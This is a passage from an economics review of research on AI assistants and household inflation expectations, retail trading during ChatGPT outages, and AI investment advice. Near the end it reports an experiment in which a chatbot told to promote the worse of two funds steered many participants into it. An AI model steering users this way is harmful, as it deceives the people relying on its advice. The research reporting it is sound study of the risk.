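The first two rows are separate because the model's training data probably ended in April 2023, although OpenAI has also given December 2023 as the cutoff. The model followed the large swings in inflation from 2020 to 2022 almost as well as the Cleveland Fed did. After April 2023 it did badly even in backtests, presumably because it had little or no text containing the answers. The Cleveland Fed's estimates did not get worse at the same point, so inflation had not simply become harder to predict.

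GPT-4 Turbo's typical error was smallest in real time, because inflation was much more stable in those months. It is more revealing that its estimates moved the wrong way in seven of the 13 months, no better than a coin toss, while the Cleveland Fed's did so in two. Thirteen months is a short record, but the backtests for the period just before it show a similar pattern.

The clearest sign that the model was reproducing known data rather than forecasting comes from a test in which Alam and colleagues set the date as May 2021 and asked for the inflation rate in May 2022. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, yet 17.5% of the answers were 8.6%, close to the actual 8.53%. PaLM may also have done well because its training data covered the inflation surge. Its forecasts returned to 2% more slowly than the professionals' did, which was more accurate during the surge.

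GPT-4 Turbo's forecasts for the year ahead were out of date as well as inaccurate. The first real-time answer put inflation at 2.9% in May 2024, falling to 2.3% a year later. The average forecast started from about the same level and followed much the same path whichever month the researchers asked. Individual answers varied considerably, more than in the backtests, so two people who asked on the same day could have received different figures. But all users would have received forecasts that didn't respond to news.

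The answers also listed reputable sources, such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the International Monetary Fund, but Alam and colleagues found no significant correlation between the sources listed and the forecasts. A reader who checked the sources would therefore have learned little about where the forecast came from.

Errors of this size matter less to households than to a central bank. Suppose someone expects inflation of 8%, an assistant forecasts 2.9%, and inflation turns out to be 2.6%. If they move their expectation halfway to the forecast, their error falls from 5.4 percentage points to 2.85. A perfect forecast would have reduced it only slightly more, to 2.7. Alam and colleagues suggest that such tools could help households anchor their expectations, but they leave the comparison with household surveys to later research.

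Searching the web can make an assistant's answer more current without improving its forecast. When Alam and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the top ten Bing results for their question, its forecasts moved more but did not necessarily become more accurate. Today's models are far more capable, and an assistant that finds the Cleveland Fed's nowcast can repeat it. GOBankingRates' *What AI Predicts About the Future of Inflation — and Your Wallet* describes one writer's test from early 2026, in which ChatGPT and Claude both quoted a recent inflation rate of 2.7% and noted that this was above the Fed's 2% target. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that users of competing assistants may get the same official numbers.

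### Models that pose as households

Other studies have models answer surveys as if they were particular people. These studies show which patterns in household beliefs a model can reproduce, and how much its answers depend on what it has been told about the person. They cannot show that assistants change anyone's expectations, because no households take part.

In *Inflation attitudes of large language models*, a Bank of England working paper, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2026) used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model. Its training data ended in September 2021, so the data contained nothing about the British inflation surge that peaked in October 2022. The researchers gave the model the age, income, housing, social class and region of individual respondents to the Bank's Inflation Attitudes Survey, along with recent inflation rates for food, restaurants, energy and everything else. Then they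 asked it how fast prices were rising and how fast they would rise over one, two and five years.

At short horizons, the simulated answers closely matched the overall survey results and official statistics. They also reproduced differences by income, social class and home ownership. Like real households, the model reacted strongly to food prices. But its answers for individuals only weakly matched what those people had told the Bank, and its sensitivity to some prices changed abruptly for no evident reason. Anesti and colleagues conclude that it had no consistent model of inflation.

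To match the spread of real answers, they adjusted the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. Disagreement among simulated households therefore depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses. The model's release date mattered even more. When Anesti and colleagues gave a series of GPT models no price information, the inflation rate in the answers rose by about three percentage points with each later year of release, even between models with the same stated training cutoff.

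Zarifhonarvar (2025), in *Generating Inflation Expectations with Large Language Models*, gave the New York Fed's survey to seven models, using the profiles of 7,580 real respondents. Answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models generally varied less than those from Llama and DeepSeek, which anyone can download. Users of a popular assistant might therefore hear a narrower range of figures than users of an open model. But each company's models had a distinct pattern of expectations, so users of different assistants would not necessarily converge on one figure. Some models forecast more inflation than occurred, as households tend to do. Models with more exposure to high-inflation periods in training tended to forecast higher rates.

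Simulated answers become more realistic when the model has more detail about each person. Lin, Sun and Yan (2025), in *Simulating Macroeconomic Expectations using LLM Agents*, gave a model people's characteristics, their earlier expectations and posts from the social network X. They compared the simulated answers with those from three human surveys (including the 2025 Michigan survey) by dividing each set of answers into ranges and measuring how closely the shares in each range matched. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity averaged about 0.8 in most cases and never fell below 0.5.

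Even so, the simulated households, and the reasons they gave, were more alike than the real ones. Lin and colleagues suggest this is likely because developers tune models on feedback from a limited number of human experts, which pulls the answers towards what experts would say, and because no description can capture all the differences between people. When the researchers removed one component at a time, people's earlier expectations mattered most for reproducing the spread of human answers, and without such details the model did not reproduce it. People who ask an assistant about inflation rarely begin by reporting their previous forecast, so the answers they get may vary less from person to person than the simulated ones did.

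AI could also distort the surveys themselves. If researchers replaced real respondents with simulated ones, or respondents let a chatbot fill in the questionnaire, measured disagreement would fall even though nobody had changed their mind.

### An experiment with real households

Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, tested what happens when people discuss inflation with an assistant. In July 2026 they surveyed about 4,000 Americans, recruited through the online research platform Prolific, and randomly divided them into four groups:

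| | No conversation with AI | Conversation with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **No inflation figures** | Control group | Conversation only |
| **Figures for past inflation** | Figures only | Figures and conversation |

The conversation lasted up to five minutes and was about inflation and what it meant for the person's spending and saving. Afterwards the researchers asked people again about their beliefs and spending plans and had them divide an imaginary windfall among assets. They also measured what people actually spent.

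This design separates what people believe from what they do about it. The figures change expectations, and the conversation supplies advice. The researchers can therefore estimate the pass-through from expectations to spending twice, once without advice and once with it:

pass-through without advice = (spending in figures-only group − spending in control group) / (expected inflation in figures-only group − expected inflation in control group)

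pass-through with advice = (spending in group with both − spending in conversation-only group) / (expected inflation in group with both − expected inflation in conversation-only group)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that seeing the figures lowers expected inflation by one point whether or not people talk to the assistant. Spending then rises by 0.1% among people without advice (a pass-through of −0.1) and by 0.5% among people with it (a pass-through of −0.5), even though expectations fell by the same amount in both groups.

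Gorodnichenko and Heil found that the assistant's advice changed how people's expectations affected their planned and actual spending. They mostly asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally recommended cutting back. But people's uncertainty, explanations of inflation and understanding of economic concepts were largely unchanged after the five-minute conversation.

The trial would very likely have detected a large change in uncertainty, but "largely unchanged" does not rule out a small one. Its registration, *Information Delivery Formats and Economic Decision-Making* (2026), lists planned group sizes of 750 people for the control group, 750 for one of the other groups and 1,250 for each of the remaining two, presumably those that talked to the assistant. A comparison between 1,250 people and 750 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations,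 and adjusting for people's earlier answers would make the test more sensitive.

The questions people asked also suggest that many users never get an inflation forecast from an assistant. If half of those who ask about the economy only want to know how to stretch their pay, the shift in the national average would be half the earlier estimate of 0.025 to 0.05 points. Such questions fit how most people experience inflation, through higher prices in their weekly shop.

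The researchers assigned participants in the trial to talk to the assistant. People who seek advice on their own may be more worried about money or more willing to follow what they read. A single short chat is also weak evidence of how consulting an assistant every week for a year would affect someone. The effect could grow with repetition or wear off as the advice becomes familiar.

### Why similar advice can matter more than similar forecasts

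Economic theory usually links inflation expectations to spending through the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. In the standard equation, planned growth in consumption is:

growth in consumption = σ × (interest rate − expected inflation − impatience)

Here σ measures how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another, and impatience is how strongly they prefer spending now to spending later. If σ is 0.5 and interest rates stay the same, a two-point rise in expected inflation lowers planned consumption growth by one percentage point, because people buy more now, before prices rise.

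Real households often don't behave this way. Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Consumption Respond to News about Inflation?*, ran an experiment in the Netherlands that lowered people's inflation expectations. Spending on durable goods, such as cars and furniture, rose sharply. Participants seem to have become more optimistic about their real incomes when they expected less inflation, which outweighed any reason to delay a purchase. This result matches the 2018 American experiment, in which people who came to expect more inflation bought fewer expensive items.

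A forecast can change beliefs but have little effect on behaviour. In an experiment described in *Essays on Economics of Beliefs* (Galashin, 2023), 2,872 credit card customers of a large bank received expert forecasts of inflation and the exchange rate. The forecasts strongly affected their expectations, but neither their card transactions nor their stated plans changed in the way standard theory predicts.

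Gorodnichenko and Heil's explanation is that people may not know what to do with a forecast. Someone who expects higher inflation could buy a car sooner, pay down a mortgage or move savings out of a bank account. With so many options, they may do none of them. An assistant's advice narrows the choice, so it could strengthen, weaken or reverse the link between expectations and spending, depending on what the assistant recommends.

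This means households' behaviour can become more alike even if their beliefs do not. Imagine ten households that all learn inflation will be two percentage points higher than they thought. Three spend 2% more to get ahead of the price rises, three spend 2% less because they feel poorer, and four change nothing. Average spending stays the same, and the standard deviation of the changes is about 1.5 percentage points. If an assistant instead persuades all ten to spend 1% less, average spending falls by 1% and the differences in their responses disappear, though their inflation expectations are unchanged.

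Real advice would vary with people's budgets, and some people would ignore it. But a general tendency to recommend cutting back would still push many households in the same direction. To detect this, a survey would have to ask about spending plans as well as inflation expectations, as Gorodnichenko and Heil did.

The advice may still be good for the people who follow it. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of adults to write requests for advice on spending and investing, then sent the requests to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. They simulated each person's lifetime, assuming the person followed the answers. In these simulations, most people moved closer to what life-cycle theory recommends, which is roughly to save when income is high so that spending can stay steady when it is low. If many people save too little, giving them all similar advice could correct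 that mistake.

### Are people more certain after asking?

It is surprising that people's uncertainty did not change, given the results of other experiments. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave 3,132 participants difficult questions that they could decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to this advice almost never declined. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and their confidence nearly doubled.

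One likely reason for the difference is that Marcoccia and colleagues' participants wanted an answer to a specific question, and the AI gave them one. Gorodnichenko and Heil's participants mostly asked about their budgets, so many may never have received an inflation forecast that could make them more certain. People can also draw on their own experience of prices when they think about inflation, but they have no similar experience to help them with an obscure factual question.

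AI assistants could reduce measured disagreement in inflation surveys without changing existing forecasts, by making people who would have said "don't know" confident enough to give a number. Suppose 90 of 100 people give an inflation forecast, with an average of 3% and a standard deviation of four percentage points, while the other ten say they don't know. If those ten start repeating an assistant's figure of 3% and the other 90 keep their forecasts, the standard deviation of all the answers falls by about 5%, to about 3.8 points.

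Marcoccia and colleagues found that people sought and followed AI advice less when they earned money for right answers and lost it for wrong ones. They also more often declined to answer, though still far less often than people who had no AI. Survey respondents lose no money for a bad inflation forecast, so little discourages them from taking one from an AI.

How much people learn from any source also depends on the state of the economy. Gorodnichenko and other co-authors compared experiments from several countries and periods. As inflation rose in advanced economies, households and firms became better informed about it and responded less to information that researchers gave them. People may therefore ask assistants about inflation most often when the answers change their expectations least.

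### Could assistants loosen long-run expectations?

None of this evidence directly shows whether assistants anchor or de-anchor long-run expectations. Alam and colleagues' forecasts, for instance, reached only 12 months ahead. But the effect will depend on which figure an assistant gives and on when the model was trained on it.

Suppose inflation jumps from 2% to 6% and later falls back to 2%. Assume that a person without an AI assistant would expect long-run inflation of 4% at the peak and 3% after the fall, and that consulting an assistant moves their expectation a quarter of the way toward the figure it gives.

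| Figure the assistant gives | Long-run expectation at the peak | Long-run expectation after the fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 3% |
| The central bank's 2% target | 3.5% | 2.75% |
| The latest inflation rate | 4.5% | 2.75% |
| A stale 2%, from a model trained before the rise | 3.5% | 2.75% |
| A stale 6%, from a model trained at the peak | — | 3.75% |

Quoting the official 2% target has the same effect on expectations as quoting an outdated 2% figure, because the number is the same. While inflation is high, either answer keeps people's long-run expectations closer to the target. This helps the central bank if the shock is temporary. If inflation stays at 6% for years, either answer makes people's forecasts worse, and everyone who asked an assistant shares the error.

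Users of a model trained at the peak may have the opposite problem and keep expecting high inflation after it has fallen. This is a realistic concern given Anesti and colleagues' finding that later GPT models gave higher inflation rates, and Zarifhonarvar's finding about models whose training data included more high inflation. Both studies had models pose as households, though, and an assistant answering a direct question could behave differently. Web search should reduce the problem if the assistant uses it. But at the peak, an assistant that searches will raise long-run expectations if it presents the latest rate as a guide to the distant future.

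The national effect would be small at present rates of use. Even the outdated answer of 6% raises a user's long-run expectation by only 0.75 points. If 20% of the population got that answer, the national average would rise by 0.15 points. Repeated exposure could matter more than a single answer, because it would offset the forgetting seen in the 2018 experiment.

An assistant's account of why prices are rising could also affect long-run expectations. Gorodnichenko and Heil's result is fairly reassuring here, because their participants explained inflation after the conversation much as people who hadn't had it did. If a chat about inflation barely changes these explanations, it is less likely to persuade people that a temporary shock is permanent. But most participants wanted help with their budgets, and a conversation about the causes of inflation might have had more effect.

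The New York Fed's data show no obvious loosening of longer-term inflation expectations as the use of assistants has grown. ABA Banking Journal's *New York Fed* (2026) reports a median five-year expectation of 3% in April 2026. That median was still 3% in October, although the one-year median had risen. This makes a large effect unlikely, but a small one remains possible because the headline medians combine people who use assistants with people who don't, and can hide changes among a minority, as they did in 2021–23.

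Comparing users with non-users would not show whether assistants change inflation expectations, since users are younger and richer. Asking the same people several times about their use of assistants and their long-run expectations would be more informative, because it would show whose expectations moved after an unexpected rise in inflation. The New York Fed's rotating panel would suit this well.

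An American trial comes closer to a direct test. Ash and co-authors (2026) registered *Central Bank Communication, Conversational AI, and Macroeconomic Expectations* in June and planned to recruit about 3,000 people that summer. A chatbot running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes the new Federal Reserve chair, Kevin Warsh, as either hawkish (inclined to keep interest rates high to fight inflation) or dovish (inclined to lower them). Some participants have a single exchange with the chatbot, and others have a longer, structured conversation. The main outcomes include short-run inflation expectations and long-run macroeconomic forecasts.

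If the two descriptions produce different long-run forecasts, the trial will show that an assistant's slant can affect anchoring. It will also show whether a longer conversation strengthens the effect. But the trial cannot show what participants would have expected without a chatbot, because all of them use one.

A Japanese trial will provide more evidence on AI models used to simulate households. Nakazono and co-authors (2026) registered *Real-Time Inflation Expectations* in July and planned the fieldwork for August. They planned to divide 1,000 people into four equal groups. One group is told the Bank of Japan's 2% inflation target, another the bank's inflation forecast and a third Japan's population growth, while the fourth gets no information. AI respondents receive the same information and answer the same questions. The researchers plan to compare the average, bias and spread of human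 and AI inflation expectations for the next 12 months and for a longer period.

Central banks could use such comparisons to decide how far to trust simulated audiences. Zarifhonarvar proposes that they test announcements on simulated households before publishing them, for example to compare simple and complex wording, or messages about the near future and the long run. A central bank would need a different test for people who learn of an announcement through ChatGPT. It would have to give ChatGPT the text, ask the questions that households ask, such as whether to put off buying a car, and check whether the answers still include the inflation target and the reasons for the decision.

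## Do investors who use AI assistants make the same trades?

Stock exchanges record every trade, so researchers can look for effects of AI on investors' trades as well as on their survey answers. The records don't show who consulted an assistant, so *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) compares trading during ChatGPT outages with trading when it was working.

### What changed when ChatGPT went down

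OpenAI's incident reports list 21 full outages that overlapped with American trading hours in 2023 and 2024. They lasted about 101 minutes on average. The study compared each five-minute interval of an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days, for the same share. The final sample had 1.56 million observations of 2,340 shares.

He used prices to identify retail trades, which are those made by ordinary individuals. Brokers often send these orders to dealers outside the exchanges, who fill them at a fraction of a cent better than the quoted price. A purchase at $19.998 or a sale at $20.002 therefore counts as retail.

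He calls the effect of AI "herding", although investors who follow the same assistant can trade alike without seeing one another's choices. If ChatGPT makes people trade alike, their trades should become less alike when it is unavailable.

| Measure | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Number of retail trades | −6.3% |
| Retail trading volume | −5.6% |
| One-sidedness of retail orders | No significant change |
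| Swings between net retail buying and net selling | +1% to 2% |
| Share of price movements common to an industry | From 20.8% to 14.1% |
| Share of retail order movements common to an industry | From 2.5% to 1.5% |
| Gap between buying and selling prices (effective spread) | −4.4% |
| Volatility within five minutes | −9% |
| Market-wide volatility | −27.5% |

The drop in trading suggests that some people use ChatGPT when deciding what to trade. As a check, He repeated the test as if each outage had happened a day earlier. Trading was then 2.4 trades per interval below normal, compared with 4.1 during the real outages. The 2.4 drop could be due to chance, but it is more than half the size of the real one, so ChatGPT's effect on trading may be smaller than 6%.

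One-sidedness, the difference between the numbers of purchases and sales divided by their total, is the most direct measure of whether people make the same trades. It averaged 29%. He expected it to fall during outages, but it rose by 0.47 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 1.1. So there is no sign that ChatGPT had been pushing people to the same side of the market.

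The balance between buying and selling did vary more from one interval to the next, which He interprets as a loss of coordination. But the balance also varies more when there are fewer trades, just as the share of heads varies more in 30 coin tosses than in 60. This extra variation could also have hidden a small fall in one-sidedness.

The paper's other evidence about beliefs is less direct. Three measures of disagreement rose by 0.05 to 0.10 standard deviations during outages. All three are based on trading volume, because people who disagree about a share's value have a reason to trade it. But news and large institutional orders can also raise volume.

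Share prices moved together much less during ChatGPT outages. Across the whole market, the common part of price movements fell from 17.0% to 11.4%, while the common part of retail orders barely fell, from 3.2% to 3.0%. If ChatGPT affects prices through retail orders, it is odd that prices changed so much more than the orders did.

The fall in market-wide volatility is also suspiciously large for a 6% drop in retail trades. He argues that ChatGPT turns the separate mistakes of individual investors into shared ones, which investors cannot avoid by holding many different shares. But the comparison days may also have been unusually turbulent. For the outage on 20 March 2023, the comparison days fell between 13 and 17 March, the week after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Markets would probably have looked calmer on 20 March with or without ChatGPT, and that outage accounts for almost a tenth of all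 the outage time. He checked that the drop in trading did not depend on days with scheduled economic announcements, but that check doesn't cover unscheduled events such as a bank failure. The sample is also small, because a million observations from 21 outages provide little more than 21 independent readings of the whole market.

Trading became cheaper during ChatGPT outages, and He links this to a change in how retail investors react to price moves. They tend to buy shares that fell overnight and sell shares that rose, which makes it easier for others to trade. This tendency was more than five times as strong when ChatGPT was down. ChatGPT may normally direct people's attention to the same news and away from shares that fell overnight. But a change that large would require many of the people who kept trading during outages to also be regular ChatGPT users.

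He also tested whether synchronized trading reflected good information or overreaction. Prices should stay down if people sell because they have learned something true, but recover if they overreact. When ChatGPT was working, prices fell in the minutes after heavy retail selling but recovered within three to five days. They recovered less after selling during outages, which suggests that ChatGPT contributes to overreaction, though the statistical evidence is weak.

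The results for buying suggest the opposite. In figures He presented in June 2026, retail purchases made during outages did worse over the next three days than purchases made at other times. This difference is statistically stronger than the matching one for selling, and it fits the view that ChatGPT helps people choose what to buy.

### What outages can and cannot show

*Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) had already used ChatGPT outages and reached a more favourable conclusion. According to He, it found that access to ChatGPT increased retail trading and made it better informed. Both papers could be right, because ChatGPT could help individual investors while making them less accurate as a group, as seeing the consensus did on Estimize.

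A study co-authored by the accounting professor Xiumin Martin comes closer to linking people's trades to what an AI model would have told them. Koziatek (2025), in *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors*, reports that since ChatGPT's release, retail investors have traded more like large institutions around companies' quarterly earnings calls. Their trades also matched an AI's reading of the news more closely, but this match almost disappeared during ChatGPT outages. If so, ChatGPT made retail investors more like professionals, who had long had better tools for processing information quickly.

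A ChatGPT outage takes away a source of advice, but it also takes some people out of the market. Suppose ChatGPT's users are mostly young technology enthusiasts who follow the same dozen companies. If some of them stop trading during an outage, the remaining trades will look more varied, even if ChatGPT had only helped them read financial reports and had never influenced which shares they bought. Researchers would need to know what each person asked and then bought to tell whether the loss of advice or the absence of these traders explains the change.

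Outages also reveal only the fast effects of AI. Someone who took ChatGPT's advice last year to put $200 a month into an index fund will still buy it this afternoon if ChatGPT is down, so the purchase looks unrelated to AI. The outage method therefore misses cases where people gradually come to own the same things. Some investors also presumably switch to Gemini or Claude during an outage, so the estimates probably understate the effect of AI as a whole.

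Even-Tov, Lourie and Nekrasov (2025) used records of individual accounts to study a longer interruption, Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. According to He's summary, the ban raised the correlation across investors' holdings and made their portfolios more volatile, but did not change their performance relative to the market. Investors apparently diversified less when they could not use ChatGPT.

### Moving into the same index funds

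*Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) links investors' conversations with an AI assistant to their transactions and holdings. The data come from Mezzi, an American wealth management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. Baldinger worked as an unpaid contractor for Mezzi and has no financial interest in it.

Investors started using the assistant at different times, which let Baldinger separate the effect of adopting it from changes that affected everyone. After adoption, investment shifted by 7.6 percentage points from individual shares to index funds, which hold all the shares in a market index. Gupta (2026), Baldinger's doctoral adviser, gives more detail in *Your Portfolio on AI*. The shift was in new purchases, where the share going to index funds rose from roughly 33% to 41%, an increase of about 23%. The change appeared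 in the month of adoption and was still there nine months later. Existing holdings changed more slowly, but in the same direction.

The benefit to investors comes from better diversification. Baldinger measures it by "return loss", the expected return that people give up by holding a poorly diversified portfolio instead of a diversified one with the same risk:

return loss = expected return of a diversified portfolio with the same risk − expected return of the investor's portfolio

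Suppose an index fund is expected to earn 6 percentage points a year more than cash, and its returns have a standard deviation of 16%. Someone keeps half their money in cash and half in one company's shares, which have the same expected return as the fund but a standard deviation of 32%. Their portfolio also has a standard deviation of 16%, but it is expected to earn only 3 points a year more than cash, so the return loss is 3 points a year.

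Adopting the assistant reduced the average return loss by 0.43 percentage points a year, or $215 on a $50,000 portfolio. The least diversified investors gained 1.01 points, or $505. These are gains in expected return for the risk taken, so an investor could still have ended up with less money by following the advice, for example by selling a share just before it doubled.

Gupta reports that investors asked about buying an index fund in 3.5% of their questions, while the assistant recommended one in 18% of its answers. When investors didn't name a share or fund, about 90% of the assistant's recommendations to buy were for funds. Investors acted within ten trading days on 36% of the answers that recommended a purchase, though some might have bought the same thing anyway.

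People who start using an assistant might already be planning to buy index funds, but a change in the assistant's standing instructions helps rule this out. In December 2025, Mezzi told the assistant to recommend specific investments more readily, and in January it reversed the change. The share of answers with an explicit recommendation rose from 18% to 33% and then fell to 6%. The share of purchases that went into funds rose by eight percentage points and then fell by eight. This is strong evidence that the answers influenced what people bought.

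Investors were more likely to follow answers that referred to their holdings. Other personal details, such as their preferences, made no detectable difference. Personalized arguments persuaded people with different portfolios to buy the same thing, although personalization is usually expected to keep people's choices different.

Gupta worries about how narrow the recommendations were. Vanguard's VTI, a fund that covers almost the whole American stock market, received 54% of them, although it holds only 16% of the assets in its category. Gupta suspects this skew in the models' recommendations came from Reddit, which has a large community of Vanguard enthusiasts.

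### Why this convergence need not create a shared error

Investors who buy the same fund become more alike, but they don't necessarily make a shared mistake. Suppose each person's return is the market's return plus a part specific to their own choice of shares, and that these specific parts are unrelated from one person to the next. The correlation between two investors' returns is then:

correlation = market variance / (market variance + specific variance)

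If the shared and specific parts of investors' returns each have a standard deviation of 16%, the correlation between two investors' returns is 0.5. According to Gupta, the specific volatility of people's purchases fell by 11% to 14% after they adopted the assistant. If the same happened to whole portfolios, the specific standard deviation would fall from 16% to about 14%, and the correlation would rise to 0.57. The standard deviation of each investor's total return would fall from 22.6% to 21.3%.

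The risk of the whole group would not change, because in a large crowd the specific parts of their risk had already cancelled out, leaving only the market's 16%. The assistant would remove mistakes that people made separately without introducing a new shared one. In the earlier example, by contrast, everyone moved towards an incorrect inflation forecast.

The effect on share prices should also be mild while people are buying. An index fund of this kind buys shares in proportion to companies' market values, so new money raises demand for all of them by roughly the same percentage. VTI's large share of the recommendations matters more to Vanguard's competitors than to share prices, because another whole-market fund would own nearly the same shares.

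Share prices could still become less accurate if too few people studied individual companies. Holders of an index fund have no reason to check whether a firm is in trouble and sell its shares. But professionals do much of this work, and people who own three fashionable shares may contribute little to it. The greater danger is that investors might all sell at once. If millions of people own the same fund and ask similar assistants what to do in a crash, bad advice could affect the whole market. Mezzi's data don't show how likely this is. Regulators have warned about this kind of correlated selling, and researchers have begun to study it in simulated markets.

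Mezzi's customers are also unusual. They chose a platform that connects all their accounts, and the assistant could see what they owned. A person who asks ChatGPT for a good share to buy, without telling it anything else, may get very different advice.

### Different questions lead to different portfolios

*AI Managed Household Portfolios* (Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan, 2026) collected share recommendations from several models every day. The models recommended poorly diversified portfolios of large companies whose shares had recently risen and were expensive relative to their book value. The recommendations mostly followed how much media attention companies were getting. The portfolios did not earn significantly more than comparable shares.

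One version of ChatGPT recommended about 20 holdings, mainly large technology companies, and kept 18% to 20% of the money in the chipmaker Nvidia, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds* (2026). The portfolio became more concentrated as ChatGPT managed it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since replaced by newer models, seemed to follow the same pattern.

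The models may favor recent winners because they predict that past returns will continue, as many human investors do. They could also be following the news, since journalists write about companies whose shares have soared. Carlin and colleagues find that media attention is the main driver, so their results are not clear evidence that the models predict future returns from past ones. Either way, people who asked different assistants for shares to buy would all end up with more of those that had recently gone up.

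This convergence is more worrying than a move into index funds because the money goes to a few companies. If a million people each invested $1,000 with 19% in Nvidia, they would buy $190 million of its shares. That is small compared with the tens of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares that investors traded on a typical day in 2025. The same amount could move a small company's share price a great deal, but the models tended to recommend large companies.

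Portfolios are more cautious when people write their own questions. Choukhmane and colleagues used prompts from 1,000 American adults to simulate investing over a lifetime. If people followed the AI's advice, over 99% would own some shares. Most of their money in risky assets would be in diversified funds, with only a few per cent in individual shares, gold or cryptocurrency. The proportion of their savings in the stock market would fall after age 45.

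So the advice has a common direction but varies from person to person. The models recommended fewer shares in response to prompts written by women and by people who knew less about finance. They recommended lower saving rates to people who had never used AI for financial advice. Over a working life, such differences added up to a gap of about 5% in wealth at retirement between groups.

To find out why men and women got different advice, Choukhmane and colleagues added random gender labels, such as "I am a man", to prompts that did not mention the writer's gender. Two-thirds of the difference in recommended shareholdings came from men and women writing different prompts. The other third came from the model answering the same prompt differently when the label changed. In a hypothetical case where men were told to hold 66% of their savings in shares and women 60%, the gap would shrink from six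 percentage points to two if both groups wrote the same kinds of prompts.

*Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, by Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles. The portfolios responded to differences between investors, and those from larger models responded more. The study found no evidence of gender discrimination, but the profiles stated each investor's experience and attitude to risk, which may have made the models less likely to infer these from gender. The models also showed some familiar human biases, such as favouring companies from the investor's own country. That bias would make users within a country more alike but keep them different from users elsewhere.

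King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* describes a test in which 190 professional advisers and nine AI models chose between seven portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the models chose safer portfolios than the professionals did, but the extra caution hardly reduced long-term volatility. Portfolio Adviser's *AI investment advice could reduce returns by £42k* adds that most of the AI set-ups placed clients in a narrow range of conservative portfolios and responded less to their circumstances. After 20 years, £100,000 would have grown to an estimated £189,100 under the most cautious set-up, compared with £230,700 under the advisers' average recommendation.

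Some of the professionals seemed to project their own investment preferences onto their clients. But some advisers were too bold and others too cautious, so their errors partly offset one another, while nearly all the models were too cautious. This is a clearer example of shared error than anything in the outage data, although the clients were fictional and nobody invested any money.

Choukhmane and colleagues also found that the models' recommendations tended to let the proportion of a portfolio held in shares drift upwards as share prices rose, even when the researchers gave the models a detailed prompt based on academic theory. If someone has $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds, and the shares double in value, shares then make up 75% of the portfolio. Under standard theory, the investor should often sell some shares to get back to 60%. Investors who rebalance this way sell after prices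 rise and buy after they fall, which steadies the market a little. If people who would otherwise have rebalanced follow the models' advice, the market will lose some of that stabilizing effect.

Records of real conversations suggest that answers about shares also vary with the user. *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 1.7 million questions about shares on one of China's largest AI platforms, according to HEC Paris. In that study, differences between users accounted for most of the variation in the answers' characteristics. Two people who ask about the same company may therefore get answers that differ in tone or detail, depending on how each usually asks.

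The tone of the answers about a share still matched unusual movements in its price on the same day. The answers may have moved prices, but one of the paper's co-authors thinks the AI mainly echoes what the market already believes. Professor Wu says in a CUHK Business School article that people who trust the answers may nonetheless act on them together and push the price up. On that view, the assistant is more like the consensus figure on Estimize than an independent forecaster.

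### Seeking confirmation and following slanted advice

Investors can also use an assistant to support what they already want to do. *The Double-Edged Mind*, a working paper from the Frankfurt research institute SAFE, reports an experiment with 374 people who made investment decisions with real money at stake. Some could use a chatbot, some a search engine, and others had no additional source. Those with the chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and stay invested, but the chatbot also strengthened their tendency to look for information that confirmed their views.

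More people would then own shares, as in the simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues, but they would still disagree about which ones to own. An optimist about electric cars and an optimist about oil could each come away with better arguments for the trade they had planned. Laboratory work by Croom (2025), summarised by He, suggests that interacting with an AI can also make people think more highly of their own ability, because they lose track of which insights were theirs. Overconfident investors tend to trade too much, even if they don't all make the same trades.

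These results seem hard to reconcile with the behavior of investors on Mezzi, who bought funds they had rarely asked about. One difference is that Mezzi's assistant had access to their holdings and could point out specific weaknesses. A chatbot that has only what the user has typed has less basis for challenging the user, and someone who asks for reasons to buy a share will probably get them.

If people follow specific recommendations, as the evidence suggests, whoever writes an assistant's instructions can also steer many investors at once. Mezzi's change in December 2025 happened to move people towards cheap, diversified funds. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told a chatbot to promote the worse of two index funds. The other fund paid more in every possible outcome, yet the share of people who chose it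 fell from 64% to 34%. Telling the 3,700 participants that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no difference. Both funds tracked the same index, so a similar campaign in the real world would barely affect share prices, and researchers would have to look for the damage in investors' returns.

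## Do simulated markets of AI traders herd?

Financial regulators fear that firms and investors who rely on similar AI models will buy and sell at the same time. When share prices fall, some investors usually sell while others buy because they think prices have dropped far enough. If most traders get the same reading of the news from similar models, there may be few buyers. Prices then fall further, which can push more investors to sell.

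*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026) traces the concern about herding to several official reports. In 2024 the International Monetary Fund listed herding among the most frequently cited risks of using AI in capital markets. The same year, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from large economies, warned about firms converging on similar models. In 2025 the Bank of England pointed to market concentration.

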